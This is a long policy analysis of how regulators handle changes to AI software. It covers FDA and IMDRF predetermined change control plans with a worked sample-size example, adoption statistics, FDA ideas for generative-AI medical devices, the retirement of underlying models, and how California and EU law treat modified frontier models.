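An AI quality standard would also need tests at regular intervals, not only after updates. Under the US quality regulation, a design change after release triggers new checks, but generative AI can drift without any distinct change, as Lenz (2026) observes about medical products in *Regulating a Moving Target*.

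Auditing the process has an advantage over certifying each model, because a company that follows a sound release procedure will probably follow it for the next version too. This depends on the auditor seeing what staff really do. After the PIP breast implant scandal, auditors should make some unannounced checks and rerun a few tests on the released model instead of only reading the results.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

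Device manufacturers choose and pay their auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient, but regulators supervise the auditors and can end their recognition. PIP paid its auditor when authorities supervised notified bodies much less closely. It is therefore tolerable for a company to pay its auditor if somebody else has real power over that auditor.

The accord gives no regulator or other outsider the right to approve or dismiss an auditor, and the auditor's reports go to the company's board committee. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, companies now grant outside testers access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. An auditor who wrote a harsh report could lose the fee and the chance to examine the next model.

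A government could assign auditors from an approved list and charge the audited companies a fee, or forbid companies from dismissing their auditors mid-contract. It could also bar auditing firms from selling advice to the companies they audit. Rotating auditors would be harder, because most people who can test a frontier model well already work in the industry. Singer, Bateman and colleagues conclude that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

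Direct reporting would be easier to introduce. If an auditor had to send its worst findings to a public authority within five days, the company could not keep them private, and the authority would not need many experts of its own to receive them. Someone would first have to define a grade 5 finding for AI companies. A good first example would be releasing a model after it had failed the developer's own safety test.

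## How does a predetermined change control plan work, and is it used?

A manufacturer normally has to make a new submission to the FDA before releasing a significant software change, however thoroughly it has tested the change. Makers of high-risk devices file many such submissions. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, 2025) reports 53,315 supplements for 1,678 devices with premarket approval by the end of 2024, or about 32 each.

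Suppose hospitals start buying a new type of CT scanner, and stroke software works less well on its images. The software's manufacturer might be able to retrain the algorithm within weeks, but hospitals would have to keep using the old version until the FDA cleared the new one. Letting manufacturers change their software at will would remove the delay, but after a few updates doctors would be relying on an algorithm that the FDA had never assessed.

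In a predetermined change control plan, or change plan, the manufacturer tells the regulator which changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what result counts as a pass. The regulator authorises the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then release a listed change without a new submission, as long as it runs the agreed tests and the software passes. The regulator has approved the tests but no longer sees the results before release.

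### From a discussion paper to an international document

The FDA proposed change plans in a discussion paper in April 2019, and it began accepting them before any law or guidance specifically covered them. In February 2020 it authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps nurses and other non-specialists take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA's conditions for that type of product included a protocol for assessing future changes.

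Congress wrote change plans into law on 29 December 2022. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer needs no further submission for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared. In October 2023, the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's MHRA published five joint principles for change plans in devices that use machine learning. Citeline's *FDA Publishes 5 PCCP Principles For ML Devices* described the principles as a foundation for international harmonisation.

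The FDA's detailed advice followed on 4 December 2024, in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The August 2025 reissue, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the same three-part structure. A year later the IMDRF completed N90, its own document on the subject.

### The three parts of a plan

IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (N90, 2026) divides a plan into a description of changes, a "change plan" and an impact assessment. The FDA calls the second part the "modification protocol", which is clearer because "change plan" could be confused with the whole plan.

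In the description of changes, the manufacturer lists each change, the reason for it and the performance it expects afterwards. The description sets boundaries so that a reviewer can tell what falls outside the plan. "Improve the algorithm" would be too vague, but "retrain the algorithm on images from these two scanner models" might be acceptable. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to release updates, if it knows, and whether a person or the software will apply them. It also states whether each change is global, meaning every customer gets the same version, or local, meaning the software is adapted to a particular hospital or patient.

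The FDA names three types of change that may suit a plan for an AI device:

- better measured performance after retraining on new data of the same kind
- new inputs or compatible equipment, such as another make of scanner or the patient's age
- use in a specific group within the patient population that the device already covers, once the manufacturer has enough data on that group

Both the FDA and the IMDRF suggest keeping the list short, because reviewers have to assess every change on it.

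In the modification protocol, the manufacturer specifies the tests for each change, including the data, performance measures, statistical methods and acceptance criteria, which are the thresholds the changed software must meet before release. The IMDRF wants these criteria to be "quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk, and clinically meaningful". The manufacturer must also check functions that it did not mean to change, since retraining software to find small clots could make it worse at finding large ones.

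The protocol also explains how the manufacturer will install the update, tell users about it, train them if necessary and monitor the new version. The manufacturer should not put planned changes on the label until it has made them. Otherwise a doctor might believe that her software already works with the hospital's new scanner.

For AI devices, the FDA asks for two further components, on data management and retraining. Manufacturers should keep test data away from the model's developers and generally collect it at different hospitals from those that supplied the training data. A model may score well on images from a hospital that supplied its training data partly because it has learned patterns specific to that hospital's scanners and staff.

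In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks. It compares the unchanged device with the device after each change alone, and explains how the tests will control the risks. It also considers how the changes affect each other and what happens if it makes all of them. For example, retraining the stroke software for new scanners might slightly lower its sensitivity, and so might a change that reduces false alarms. Each loss could be tolerable on its own, but together they could leave too many patients without an alert.

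The IMDRF adds five principles, which carry the same headings as those the US, Canada and the UK published in 2023.

| Principle | What it asks of the manufacturer |
|---|---|
| Focused and bounded | List specific changes, all within the original intended use |
| Risk-based | Let the risks determine the plan's design, and manage them in the existing risk process |
| Evidence-based | Keep producing evidence that the device is safe and effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks |
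| Transparent | Tell users how the device performs before and after a change, and give regulators enough detail to decide |
| Total product lifecycle | Keep using new data, users' experience and risk management for as long as the device exists |

Most of this is good practice for any medical device. The "focused and bounded" principle is what makes advance approval defensible, because a regulator can't sensibly approve a test for a change that nobody has described.

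### What a manufacturer cannot do under a plan

Every change must stay within the device's original intended use. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company makes software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The company retrains the model under its plan and finds that the new version can also predict instability before it begins. The company can't advertise this new ability without a new submission, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions and a doctor would use a prediction differently from an alarm.

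The FDA expects the manufacturer to commit in the protocol not to release a change that fails a test, and to record the failure. The manufacturer also cannot easily rewrite the protocol after a disappointing result, because revising the plan generally requires new authorisation. The IMDRF notes that some countries may allow minor revisions without it.

A device that deviates from its plan is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, so the FDA can seek to seize it or ask a court to stop its sale. The manufacturer's quality system also matters, because the manufacturer runs the tests without a reviewer overseeing them. In the premarket approval route, the FDA must refuse a plan if the manufacturer's methods or facilities break the quality rules. In the 510(k) route, it may refuse clearance if the failings are likely to present a serious risk to health.

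Congress also dealt with the chains of comparison that weaken 510(k) clearance. A competitor that uses a device with a change plan as its predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not a version the manufacturer later updated under the plan. The updated version can serve as a predicate only after it receives its own clearance.

The FDA is willing to consider plans under which software updates itself, but suggests that the manufacturer limit how far the software may change. Its guidance also applies to devices that use generative AI, but contains no advice specific to them.

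### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a company's stroke software has a sensitivity of 92%, meaning it catches 92 of every 100 blocked arteries. The company's change plan allows it to retrain the algorithm on images from new scanners. To meet the acceptance criterion, the retrained algorithm must show a sensitivity above 89% in a test on images from those scanners.

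A test on a few dozen patients would not settle the matter, because the result could easily be luck. The company therefore accepts two limits on error. If the true sensitivity is only 89%, the software should have no more than a 5% chance of passing (a one-sided 5% error). If the true sensitivity is still 92%, it should have an 80% chance of passing, which statisticians call 80% power. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.645 and 0.842. The usual approximation for the number of patients with a blocked artery, n, is then:

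n = [(1.645 × √(0.89 × 0.11) + 0.842 × √(0.92 × 0.08)) ÷ (0.92 − 0.89)]²

The numerator is about 0.743. Dividing by 0.03 gives 24.77, and squaring that gives about 613.4, so the company needs 614 positive cases.

To pass, the software must catch at least 560 of the 614 blockages, or 91.2%. A result of 90% would fail, even though it is above the 89% threshold, because the true sensitivity could still be below 89%. This test is stricter than the one Aidoc's stroke software met in 2026, which required only the central estimate to exceed the threshold.

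The choice of threshold has a large effect on the cost.

| Sensitivity the test must show | Positive cases needed if the true sensitivity is 92% |
|---|---|
| Above 87% | 245 |
| Above 89% | 614 |
| Above 90% | 1,303 |
| Above 91% | 4,887 |

If one scan in ten shows a blockage, the company would have to collect about 6,140 consecutive scans from the new machines to find 614 positive cases. It could save work by selecting scans known to be positive, provided it does not favour the easy ones. It also needs a criterion for false alarms, since software that sent an alert for every scan would have perfect sensitivity.

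Now suppose the retrained software catches 552 of the 614 blockages, or 89.9%, and so fails the test. The company records the result, leaves the old version in place and looks for the cause. If the cause has nothing to do with the plan, such as a batch of damaged image files, the company may run the test again. It can't lower the threshold to 88%, because that would change the plan. If it still wants to release this version, it will probably need a new submission.

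The company may have been unlucky, since a test with 80% power will fail one adequate version in five. But allowing unlimited attempts would be worse. If the company tested ten versions on fresh patients, each with a true sensitivity of only 89%, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one passed. A careful protocol should therefore limit the number of attempts or raise the pass mark for later ones.

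The fixed threshold of 89% also protects against slow decline. If the plan only required each version to come within three percentage points of the last, five updates could lower sensitivity from 92% to 77% without violating the plan. The FDA asks manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version.

### An update to software for lung disease

Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 with a change plan. The original version used only the scan. The manufacturer, Imvaria, has since developed a second version that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and reverts to the original when those details are missing.

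*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tested the update. The test ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The results had to show, at a one-sided 5% error rate, that the new version was no more than ten percentage points worse than the old one, the margin the company had set in its protocol. The new version also had to meet the original device's targets for sensitivity and for specificity, which is the share of patients without the disease whom the software correctly rules out.

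| Measure | Original version | Updated version | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The update passed comfortably, and the change plan worked as intended, letting the company improve its software without running a new clinical study or waiting for another review. But the updated software correctly identified only three more patients out of 83, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that chance could explain the improvement.

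The test was also fairly lenient, which matters because a plan protects patients only as well as the test that the company proposes and the regulator accepts. A ten-point margin is wide for software that starts at 41%, because a version that missed nearly a quarter of the cases the original caught could in principle still count as "not worse". The company reused the patients on whom it had tested the original version, whose records date from 2005 to 2018. This allows a fair comparison between the two versions, but it can't show how either performs on newer scanners. The FDA asks manufacturers who reuse test data how they will stop developers from learning too much about it. Most of the researchers work for Imvaria, so an outside check would be useful.

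### Japan, Canada, the UK and the EU

Japan has had a similar scheme since September 2020, under a 2019 amendment to its law on drugs and devices. The regulator confirms a manufacturer's plan, and the manufacturer then notifies the authorities of each planned change instead of applying for a new approval. In the US, a manufacturer documents the update in its own quality system and summarises it for the FDA in its next submission. The Japanese authorities therefore have more up-to-date information on which version is on the market.

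Under Health Canada's guidance on machine-learning devices, completed in February 2025, a manufacturer can include a change plan in its licence application and then make the changes the plan covers without amending its licence. The MHRA helped write the 2023 principles and intends to provide for change plans, but EU rules on software changes matter as much as British ones for the CE-marked devices that Britain admits.

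Under the EU's AI Act, a provider of a high-risk AI system must repeat the conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the law, after any "substantial modification". For a system that continues to learn after release, a change does not count as substantial if the provider "pre-determined" it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. This resembles a change plan, but the Act is much less specific. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law does not state how much detail the description needs. One notified body might accept "periodic retraining to maintain performance", while another might want the number of test cases and the pass mark. Carvalho makes a similar complaint, and notes that the Act requires the European Commission to write guidelines on the subject.

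EU device law has no direct equivalent. Notified bodies mostly supervise changes through the manufacturer's quality system, so a company could qualify for the AI Act's exception and still need its notified body to agree to the same update under device law. EU guidance on how the two laws fit together does discuss change plans, according to *Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union*. The Commission has time to clarify this because the AI Act's high-risk duties will not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

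Differences like these make a plan less useful to a company that sells in many countries. The company may have to wait months to release an update in Germany that it can already release in the US, and support two versions in the meantime. A regulator that relies on another regulator's assessment also has to decide whether to accept only the current version of the device or all the future versions the plan allows.

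### Should AI software have its own rules?

The IMDRF's and the FDA's guidance differ in scope. *FDA, IMDRF at loggerheads over scope of PCCP guidances* (McCarty, 2025) reported that the IMDRF's 2025 draft overlapped awkwardly with the US approach. The IMDRF wrote one document for all medical device software, with or without AI. The FDA has one policy for AI software and another for all other devices, which groups ordinary software with pumps and implants.

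The IMDRF kept its broader scope in the final version, so N90 has no separate sections on training data and retraining, which ordinary software does not need. An AI software manufacturer that followed only N90 would probably leave out things an FDA reviewer expects.

The FDA and the IMDRF don't seem to be seriously at odds, given that an FDA official co-chairs the IMDRF's software group. The statute covers all types of device, and in *Final Guidance* (2025), an FDA webinar for manufacturers, an official described the agency's policies for AI and for other devices as consistent at a high level. The policy for other devices was still a draft at the time, but manufacturers could already submit plans for any device. The IMDRF's approach is simpler for a company that sells both AI and other software, while the FDA's allows more specific advice about AI, where most of the difficult questions about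 data arise.

### How many devices have a plan?

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) provides the best count so far. It identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which 43 (5.4%) had a change plan. Two other counts also found low use.

| Source | Devices covered | With a plan | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
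| Carvalho | 1,016 AI devices, to the end of 2024 | 15 | 1.5% |
| Dabek and colleagues | 794 AI devices, 2023 to 2025 | 43 | 5.4% |
| *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* | 870 radiology AI devices, to April 2026 | 34 | 3.9% |

The figures from Carvalho and the radiology review understate current use because they include many devices that the FDA authorised before change plans existed. The number of plans is rising. Of the 34 radiology devices with plans, the FDA cleared 22 in 2025. Across all types of device, Carvalho found 53 with plans at the end of 2024, and the radiology review found 170 by April 2026. Only 15 of Carvalho's 53 were AI devices, which is surprising because the FDA developed the mechanism with AI in mind.

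The public can't always see what the plans contain. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) gives the reporting rates that Dabek and colleagues found. Among the devices with plans, a list of changes was reported for 90%, a modification protocol for 83%, a plan for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. All four were reported for 72%. The FDA reviewed every plan before authorising it, so the gaps may be in the published summaries rather than the plans.

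The radiology review scored the documentation on an eight-point scale. The average was five, and some devices scored zero. For nine of the 34 devices, the FDA's database did not match the device's own summary. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or specified how far performance would have to fall before the company retrained the model. A hospital can therefore learn that its software may change, but it often cannot find out what would prompt a change.

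### Why do so few manufacturers use one?

Use of these plans has been low partly because they are new. The FDA did not complete its guidance until December 2024, and a company that was already preparing a submission had little reason to start again to include a plan. The rise in 2025 fits this explanation. But the law had been in force since the end of 2022, and manufacturers had had draft guidance to work from since April 2023.

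Many companies may also expect to make few significant changes. The radiology review found 1,080 submissions for 870 devices, so only about 210 were repeats, and most devices had probably been submitted only once. *AEGIS* also notes that AI devices on the market are generally locked after authorisation. A company that expects to make one significant change in five years saves at most one submission by writing a plan. This evidence is ambiguous, however, because companies might update their software more often if each update were less trouble, and change plans are meant to reduce that trouble.

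The ordinary route is also not very slow for small changes. The FDA cleared Viz.ai's revised labelling in 22 days. A change plan takes extra work before the company has earned anything from the product, and the IMDRF warns that it can delay the launch. If the FDA and the company can't agree on the plan, the FDA may authorise the device once the company withdraws the plan. A company short of money will be tempted to withdraw it. The company can add a plan later, but only with a new submission. The IMDRF suggests including the plan when the company first applies to change the device, so that it doesn't delay the launch.

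Legal and commercial risks may deter some companies. Deviating from the plan can make the device illegal to sell. The FDA also recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes and how the company will test them, which could reveal its product plans to competitors. Companies can leave out trade secrets. The incomplete summaries may reflect a wish to reveal little, but they could also result from carelessness.

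Lack of experience seems a weaker explanation, because Dabek and colleagues found that manufacturers with differing levels of experience had obtained plans. They attribute the low use to "unidentified barriers". The most likely barrier is that for many devices the plan costs more than it saves. If so, plans should be most common among companies that update their products often and for high-risk devices, whose manufacturers file many supplements. Researchers could check this by comparing the number of earlier submissions for devices with and without plans.

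Dabek and colleagues call the low use of the plans a possible "missed opportunity" for improving devices, but that is true only if companies would have used them to make worthwhile updates. The three counts cover plans, not the updates made under them, so they don't measure how often manufacturers have updated devices under their plans or how many proposed updates failed their tests.

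## What happens when a medical device is built on a general-purpose model?

When a medical device runs on a general-purpose model, the manufacturer may not control when its software changes, because another company owns the model and may alter or withdraw it. A change plan depends on the manufacturer having that control. The manufacturer is still responsible for the device's safety.

Suppose a company sells an app for patients who have just gone home after heart surgery. The app asks how they feel and tells them whether to rest, phone a nurse or call an ambulance. The company wrote the instructions and designed the screens, but the replies come from a model on an AI developer's servers. The developer then adjusts the model because ordinary users complain that it sends them to the doctor too readily. Most users prefer the new version, but in the app it tells a patient with an infected wound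 to rest.

The app's maker might never hear of the change, and even if it did, it could not see what the developer had altered. The law firm Hall Render explains in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) that the underlying model can affect when a device refuses to answer and how it formats its output. Yet the device maker may know little about how the developer trained and tested the model.

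Medical device law does not generally cover the developer of the general-purpose model. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes the FDA as saying that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". A developer that makes no medical claims for its model can therefore stay outside device regulation, even if many devices depend on the model.

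Few, if any, such devices have reached the US market, and sources disagree on whether any have. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that the FDA had authorised a device using generative AI. Innolitics points to UpDoc's software, cleared by the FDA in December 2025, which includes a language model working under a clinician's supervision. The disagreement may be partly about definitions, since Innolitics describes the product as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol.

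### The FDA asks how to judge risk

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper sets no policy, and the FDA left open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas.

Binding rules could be years away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's policy on change plans also began with a discussion paper. Detailed guidance took more than five years, and at that pace guidance on generative AI would arrive in 2032. But the FDA was authorising change plans well before it wrote the guidance, so companies may first learn its policy on generative AI from individual decisions.

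The FDA suggests placing each function of a device on a grid, with one axis for how independently the function acts and the other for how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence has four levels, which the heart surgery app could reach by adding features.

| Level of activity | What the app might do |
|---|---|
| Information that directs no action | Estimate the patient's risk of returning to hospital |
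| Information that directs action | Tell the patient to call an ambulance |
| Action under a clinician's supervision | Change a drug dose with a nurse overseeing it |
| Fully autonomous action | Change the dose by itself |

More independence generally means more risk, but the consequences can matter more than the degree of independence. Advice on treating poison ivy with hydrocortisone cream ranks as low risk, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks as high risk, although both only provide information. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that, among functions that act, the FDA considers prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

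The grid resembles the IMDRF's older matrix for software, but the FDA would give more weight to what the software tells people. An instruction to change an insulin dose would count as directing action even if the app added "talk to your doctor". The FDA would also judge whole conversations, since a chat that begins with general information can drift into instructions. This adjustment makes sense for a product whose maker can't write out every answer in advance. It also makes the manufacturer's statement of intended use less decisive than it is for a product like Viz.ai's stroke software.

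It is unclear how the grid would work in practice. Covington notes that the FDA has not matched it to the three device classes or said how much evidence each part would require. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supported the two axes but asked for objective criteria and worked examples. It worried that a small difference in how a company describes its product could greatly change the company's duties, so that companies would design products to fit the grid's boundaries instead of addressing the risks. The Chamber also objected to treating a function as riskier simply because patients use it. That objection is reasonable when a patient will discuss the output at a later appointment, but the heart surgery app gives advice when no clinician is there to correct it.

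### Testing a device as if it were a doctor

Medical students pass examinations and then practise under supervision, rather than being tested on every patient they might meet. The FDA is considering a similar sequence for generative AI devices, starting with benchmarking, which means running the device through large sets of test cases without involving patients. The FDA lists ten things to test, in four groups, and each manufacturer would choose those that suit its device.

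| Group | Examples of what the tests would look for |
|---|---|
| Safety | Failing to recognise an emergency, false confidence, or refusing reasonable requests |
| Clinical proficiency | Gaps in medical knowledge, missed follow-up questions and wrong dose calculations |
| Generalisability | Different answers to the same question in other words, or worse results for some dialects |
| Acting through tools | Failing to notice a tool's error, or taking an irreversible step without a human check |

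The manufacturer would set the pass marks beforehand and use graders independent of both itself and the model's developer. The FDA would accept another language model as the grader if it met the same standard of independence. The developer may have trained the model on public test sets, so a high score on them may show only that the model has seen the answers.

The next stage, clinical confirmation, would check the device in conditions closer to real care. Innolitics lists five methods in order of rigour:

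- running the device on stored records of real patients
- "shadow deployment", in which it works alongside real care but nobody treating the patient sees its output
- conversations with actors trained to play patients
- having clinicians judge its handling of real cases
- a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial

Not every device would need a prospective study. When a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. Digital Health Insights found it unclear how this standard would fit with liability for harm, and a patient may reasonably expect software that advises thousands of people to do better than the median clinician.

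The manufacturer would test the finished device, with its own instructions and safeguards, rather than the general-purpose model alone. This is the right approach because the same model could be safe in an app that explains hospital letters and unsafe in one that adjusts insulin. But it also means the manufacturer would have to retest each device when it moves to a new model.

The comparison with doctors has limits, because a doctor who passes a hard examination can usually handle easier cases in the same field, while a language model may solve a rare diagnosis and then get a unit conversion wrong. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce therefore wants manufacturers to test specific tasks and avoid claims of general "competency". Lenz observes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that manufacturers already do, so the new names may confuse people.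 She also thinks the FDA skipped the earlier question of how a manufacturer should write design requirements for a product whose outputs vary. Without those requirements, the manufacturer has no firm basis for choosing its pass marks.

### Less evidence before release, more monitoring afterwards

The FDA also asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative AI device in return for closer monitoring once it is in use. It mentions repeating the benchmark tests periodically, having clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watching for a decline in performance.

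Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device companies, strongly supports the exchange. It argues that monitoring covers the versions patients actually use, while a pre-release study measures one version on one group of patients, often months before launch, and can cost enough to bankrupt a small company.

But monitoring can be slow to find rare, serious errors. Suppose one conversation in 50 with the heart surgery app concerns an emergency, and the app misses one emergency in 100. It would then wrongly reassure someone once in every 5,000 conversations. If clinicians review a random 1% of all conversations, they will find on average one such error for every 500,000 conversations the app has, by which time it will have missed about 100 emergencies. The company could find these errors much faster by checking the conversations of patients who later went to hospital, but it would need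 the hospitals' records.

The FDA may not make the exchange even if the comments favour it. Lenz notes that earlier guidance already allowed data collected after release to fill some gaps, but that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to use this option. She adds that some of the monitoring ideas may require new legal authority. The FDA should reserve the exchange for functions where an error does limited harm, or where a clinician sees the output in time to correct it.

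### A confidential file about the model

A company that makes capsules for several drug firms can file its recipe with the FDA once and let each firm refer to it. The FDA has a similar programme for devices and asks whether AI developers should use it to file "Foundation Model Device Master Files" ("foundation model" is the FDA's term for a general-purpose model).

The developer would voluntarily send the FDA a confidential file about its model. Hall Render says the file would likely include the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures, its results on medical tests and for different groups of patients, and the developer's commitments on updates. A device maker that wanted to use the model would ask the developer for permission to cite the file in its own application. The FDA's reviewers could then read the file, although the device maker might never see it.

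Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use. The device maker would still have to prove that its device is safe, because the model's developer cannot do so without seeing the device's instructions, its users and the setting in which they will use it.

The file would save work when twenty companies build on the same model, and it would give reviewers information they might otherwise lack. It would help the device maker less, because the maker has to manage the model's risks but can't read the file. A reviewer might know that the model handles drug names poorly in Spanish while the company selling the app to Spanish speakers does not. Developers could reduce this problem by writing a second, less sensitive version for device makers. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to document the models' capabilities and limitations for companies that build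 on them.

Developers may not bother to file, and the FDA acknowledges that they have "limited incentive to disclose". Preparing a file would take staff time and risk leaking trade secrets. Any promise about updates would also restrict what they could do with a product they sell mainly to other industries. In return, their model would become more attractive to device makers, who are probably a small share of their customers. Innolitics suggests that developers could compete by publishing such information in their model documentation. That seems more likely if hospitals and device makers start refusing models without it.

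### The developer retires the model

Suppose the FDA has cleared the heart surgery app, and the model's developer announces that in six months it will shut down the version the app runs on. The app's maker has several options and will probably combine them.

| Option | What the app's maker does | What it needs from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | Keeps using the cleared version for as long as it can | A version that nobody alters, and a guaranteed end date |
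| Retesting | Tests the app on the replacement model | Early access, and a period when both versions run |
| Change plan | Switches models after passing tests the FDA has already authorised | Enough information to describe the replacement in advance |
| New submission | Asks the FDA to review the app with the new model | The old version until the FDA decides, and information for reviewers |

Pinning means the app always calls one named version of the model instead of the newest one. It prevents surprise changes only if the developer also doesn't change the filters and hidden instructions around the model. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate pinning and notice of changes now. In an October 2024 pre-submission, it asked the FDA whether rerunning a performance test every night would be enough to catch unexpected model changes by a cloud company. Such a test is a useful backstop, but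 it can only catch changes that affect the cases it includes.

A device maker that pins its product to one version of a model still loses access when the developer switches that version off. The maker could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own servers, but it would then have to secure and maintain the model itself, and would get no automatic fix if researchers found a dangerous fault.

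The maker needs to retest the app whichever legal route it takes. It can use its pre-clearance tests as a baseline and put the same cases to the old and new versions. But showing with 95% confidence that the app misses fewer than 1% of emergencies takes 299 emergencies with no misses, or 473 with one. The maker should also put each case to the model several times, because the answers vary, but repeated answers about one patient don't count as separate patients.

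The maker then has to decide whether the switch needs the FDA's agreement. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering a range of approaches to changes, from letting manufacturers document them in their own quality systems to requiring authorisation in advance. The agency also asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate changes made by a model's developer. Until the FDA decides, a cautious company would treat a switch to a new model as a significant change if it could alter advice about emergencies.

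A change plan would be the most convenient route, but the maker would have to describe the replacement model before its developer had built it. Hall Render warns that changes to generative AI may be hard to specify in advance. In Britain, the MHRA has tested change plans on a summarisation tool in its AI Airlock, a scheme for trying out regulatory approaches on real products. It also considered whether a plan could cover replacing the language model.

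The case for allowing the new model is that patients experience the app's behaviour, not its components. If the new version passes the same tests under the same instructions, the regulator has the assurance it asked for. But the maker wrote those tests with the old model's weaknesses in mind. A new model might catch every infection but recommend painkillers that interact with the patient's other drugs, which nobody tested for because the old model never did it. A plan for replacing the model would be easier to defend if the language model only turned patients' words into answers on a checklist and a fixed protocol chose the advice. The model could then go wrong in fewer ways, and the maker could test most of them.

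If no plan covers the switch, the maker files a new submission. Six months might be enough to retest and get a decision if the replacement is available on the first day and nothing goes wrong. If the developer shuts down the old version before the FDA decides, the maker has to either suspend the app, which would leave patients who rely on it worse off, or run it on a model the FDA has not reviewed for it, which could put them in danger.

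### What device makers need from frontier developers

The FDA received more than 500 comments on its paper, and their advice varied widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors wanted technology companies to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance, because the companies are best placed to evaluate them. Their argument is reasonable, since doctors don't have time to test language models. But the heart surgery app involves two technology companies, and the one accountable to the FDA knows less about the model than the other.

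Giving advance notice of changes would take a frontier developer little effort. Device makers need to know the date, what the developer altered and which abilities got worse in its own tests. Stable versions are more expensive to provide, because the developer has to keep old models running for a few customers. They can also conflict with safety. If someone finds a way to make a model explain how to build a weapon, the developer should fix every version at once, including those used in medical devices. A contract could allow emergency fixes as long as the developer tells device makers immediately and gives them a way to retest.

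Model developers and device makers could also share test results with each other. If one device maker discovers that a new version of a model misreads drug doses, other devices built on that model probably have the same fault. The companies that make them may not know of each other, but the developer knows all its customers and could warn them.

A small device maker has little power to demand any of this from a company with a billion users. The FDA could help by refusing to clear higher-risk devices unless the maker can show that it controls which version of the model the device uses. Developers that wanted medical customers would then have to offer stable versions. Some might leave the medical market instead, and device makers would have fewer models to choose from, perhaps none of them the best. Having less choice seems acceptable for an app that decides whether to call an ambulance, but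 harder to justify for one that explains a hospital letter.

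## Could a frontier model be updated under a change plan agreed in advance?

Companies that build products on a frontier model would have fewer surprises if its developer and a regulator agreed in advance which updates the developer could make and how it would test them. This looks feasible for some updates, such as retraining a safety filter, but much less so for switching to a new base model. No current law on frontier models provides for such a plan, and any plan would have to work alongside the rules on modified models in California and the EU.

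### What the law requires when a model changes

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report may appear on the same day as the model. Large developers (those with yearly revenue above $500 million) must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. The law does not define "substantially modified" but leaves each large developer to explain, in its published framework, how it determines when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures".

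Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), computation spent on later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts towards the 10²⁶ operations that make something a frontier model, so enough updates can bring a model under the law. The Legislature did not specify how much change counts as substantial for a model already above that threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses as its framework under the California law, has no test for substantial change either.

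The EU has a numerical test, but it applies only to companies that modify somebody else's model. Such a company becomes a provider if the modification uses "more than one-third of the original model's training compute", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and its duties then cover only the modification. The law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes the figure as an indicative criterion for a "significant change" in generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Other criteria apply if the original model's training compute is unavailable. For models with systemic risk, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives a threshold of one-third of 10²⁵ operations.

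Because the threshold is a third of the computation used to train the original model, another company could use almost 10²⁶ operations to modify a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ without becoming a provider. That is nearly ten times the computation at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The original developer cannot trigger the test at all, because the guidelines treat its later work as part of the same model's lifecycle and never as a new model, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains.

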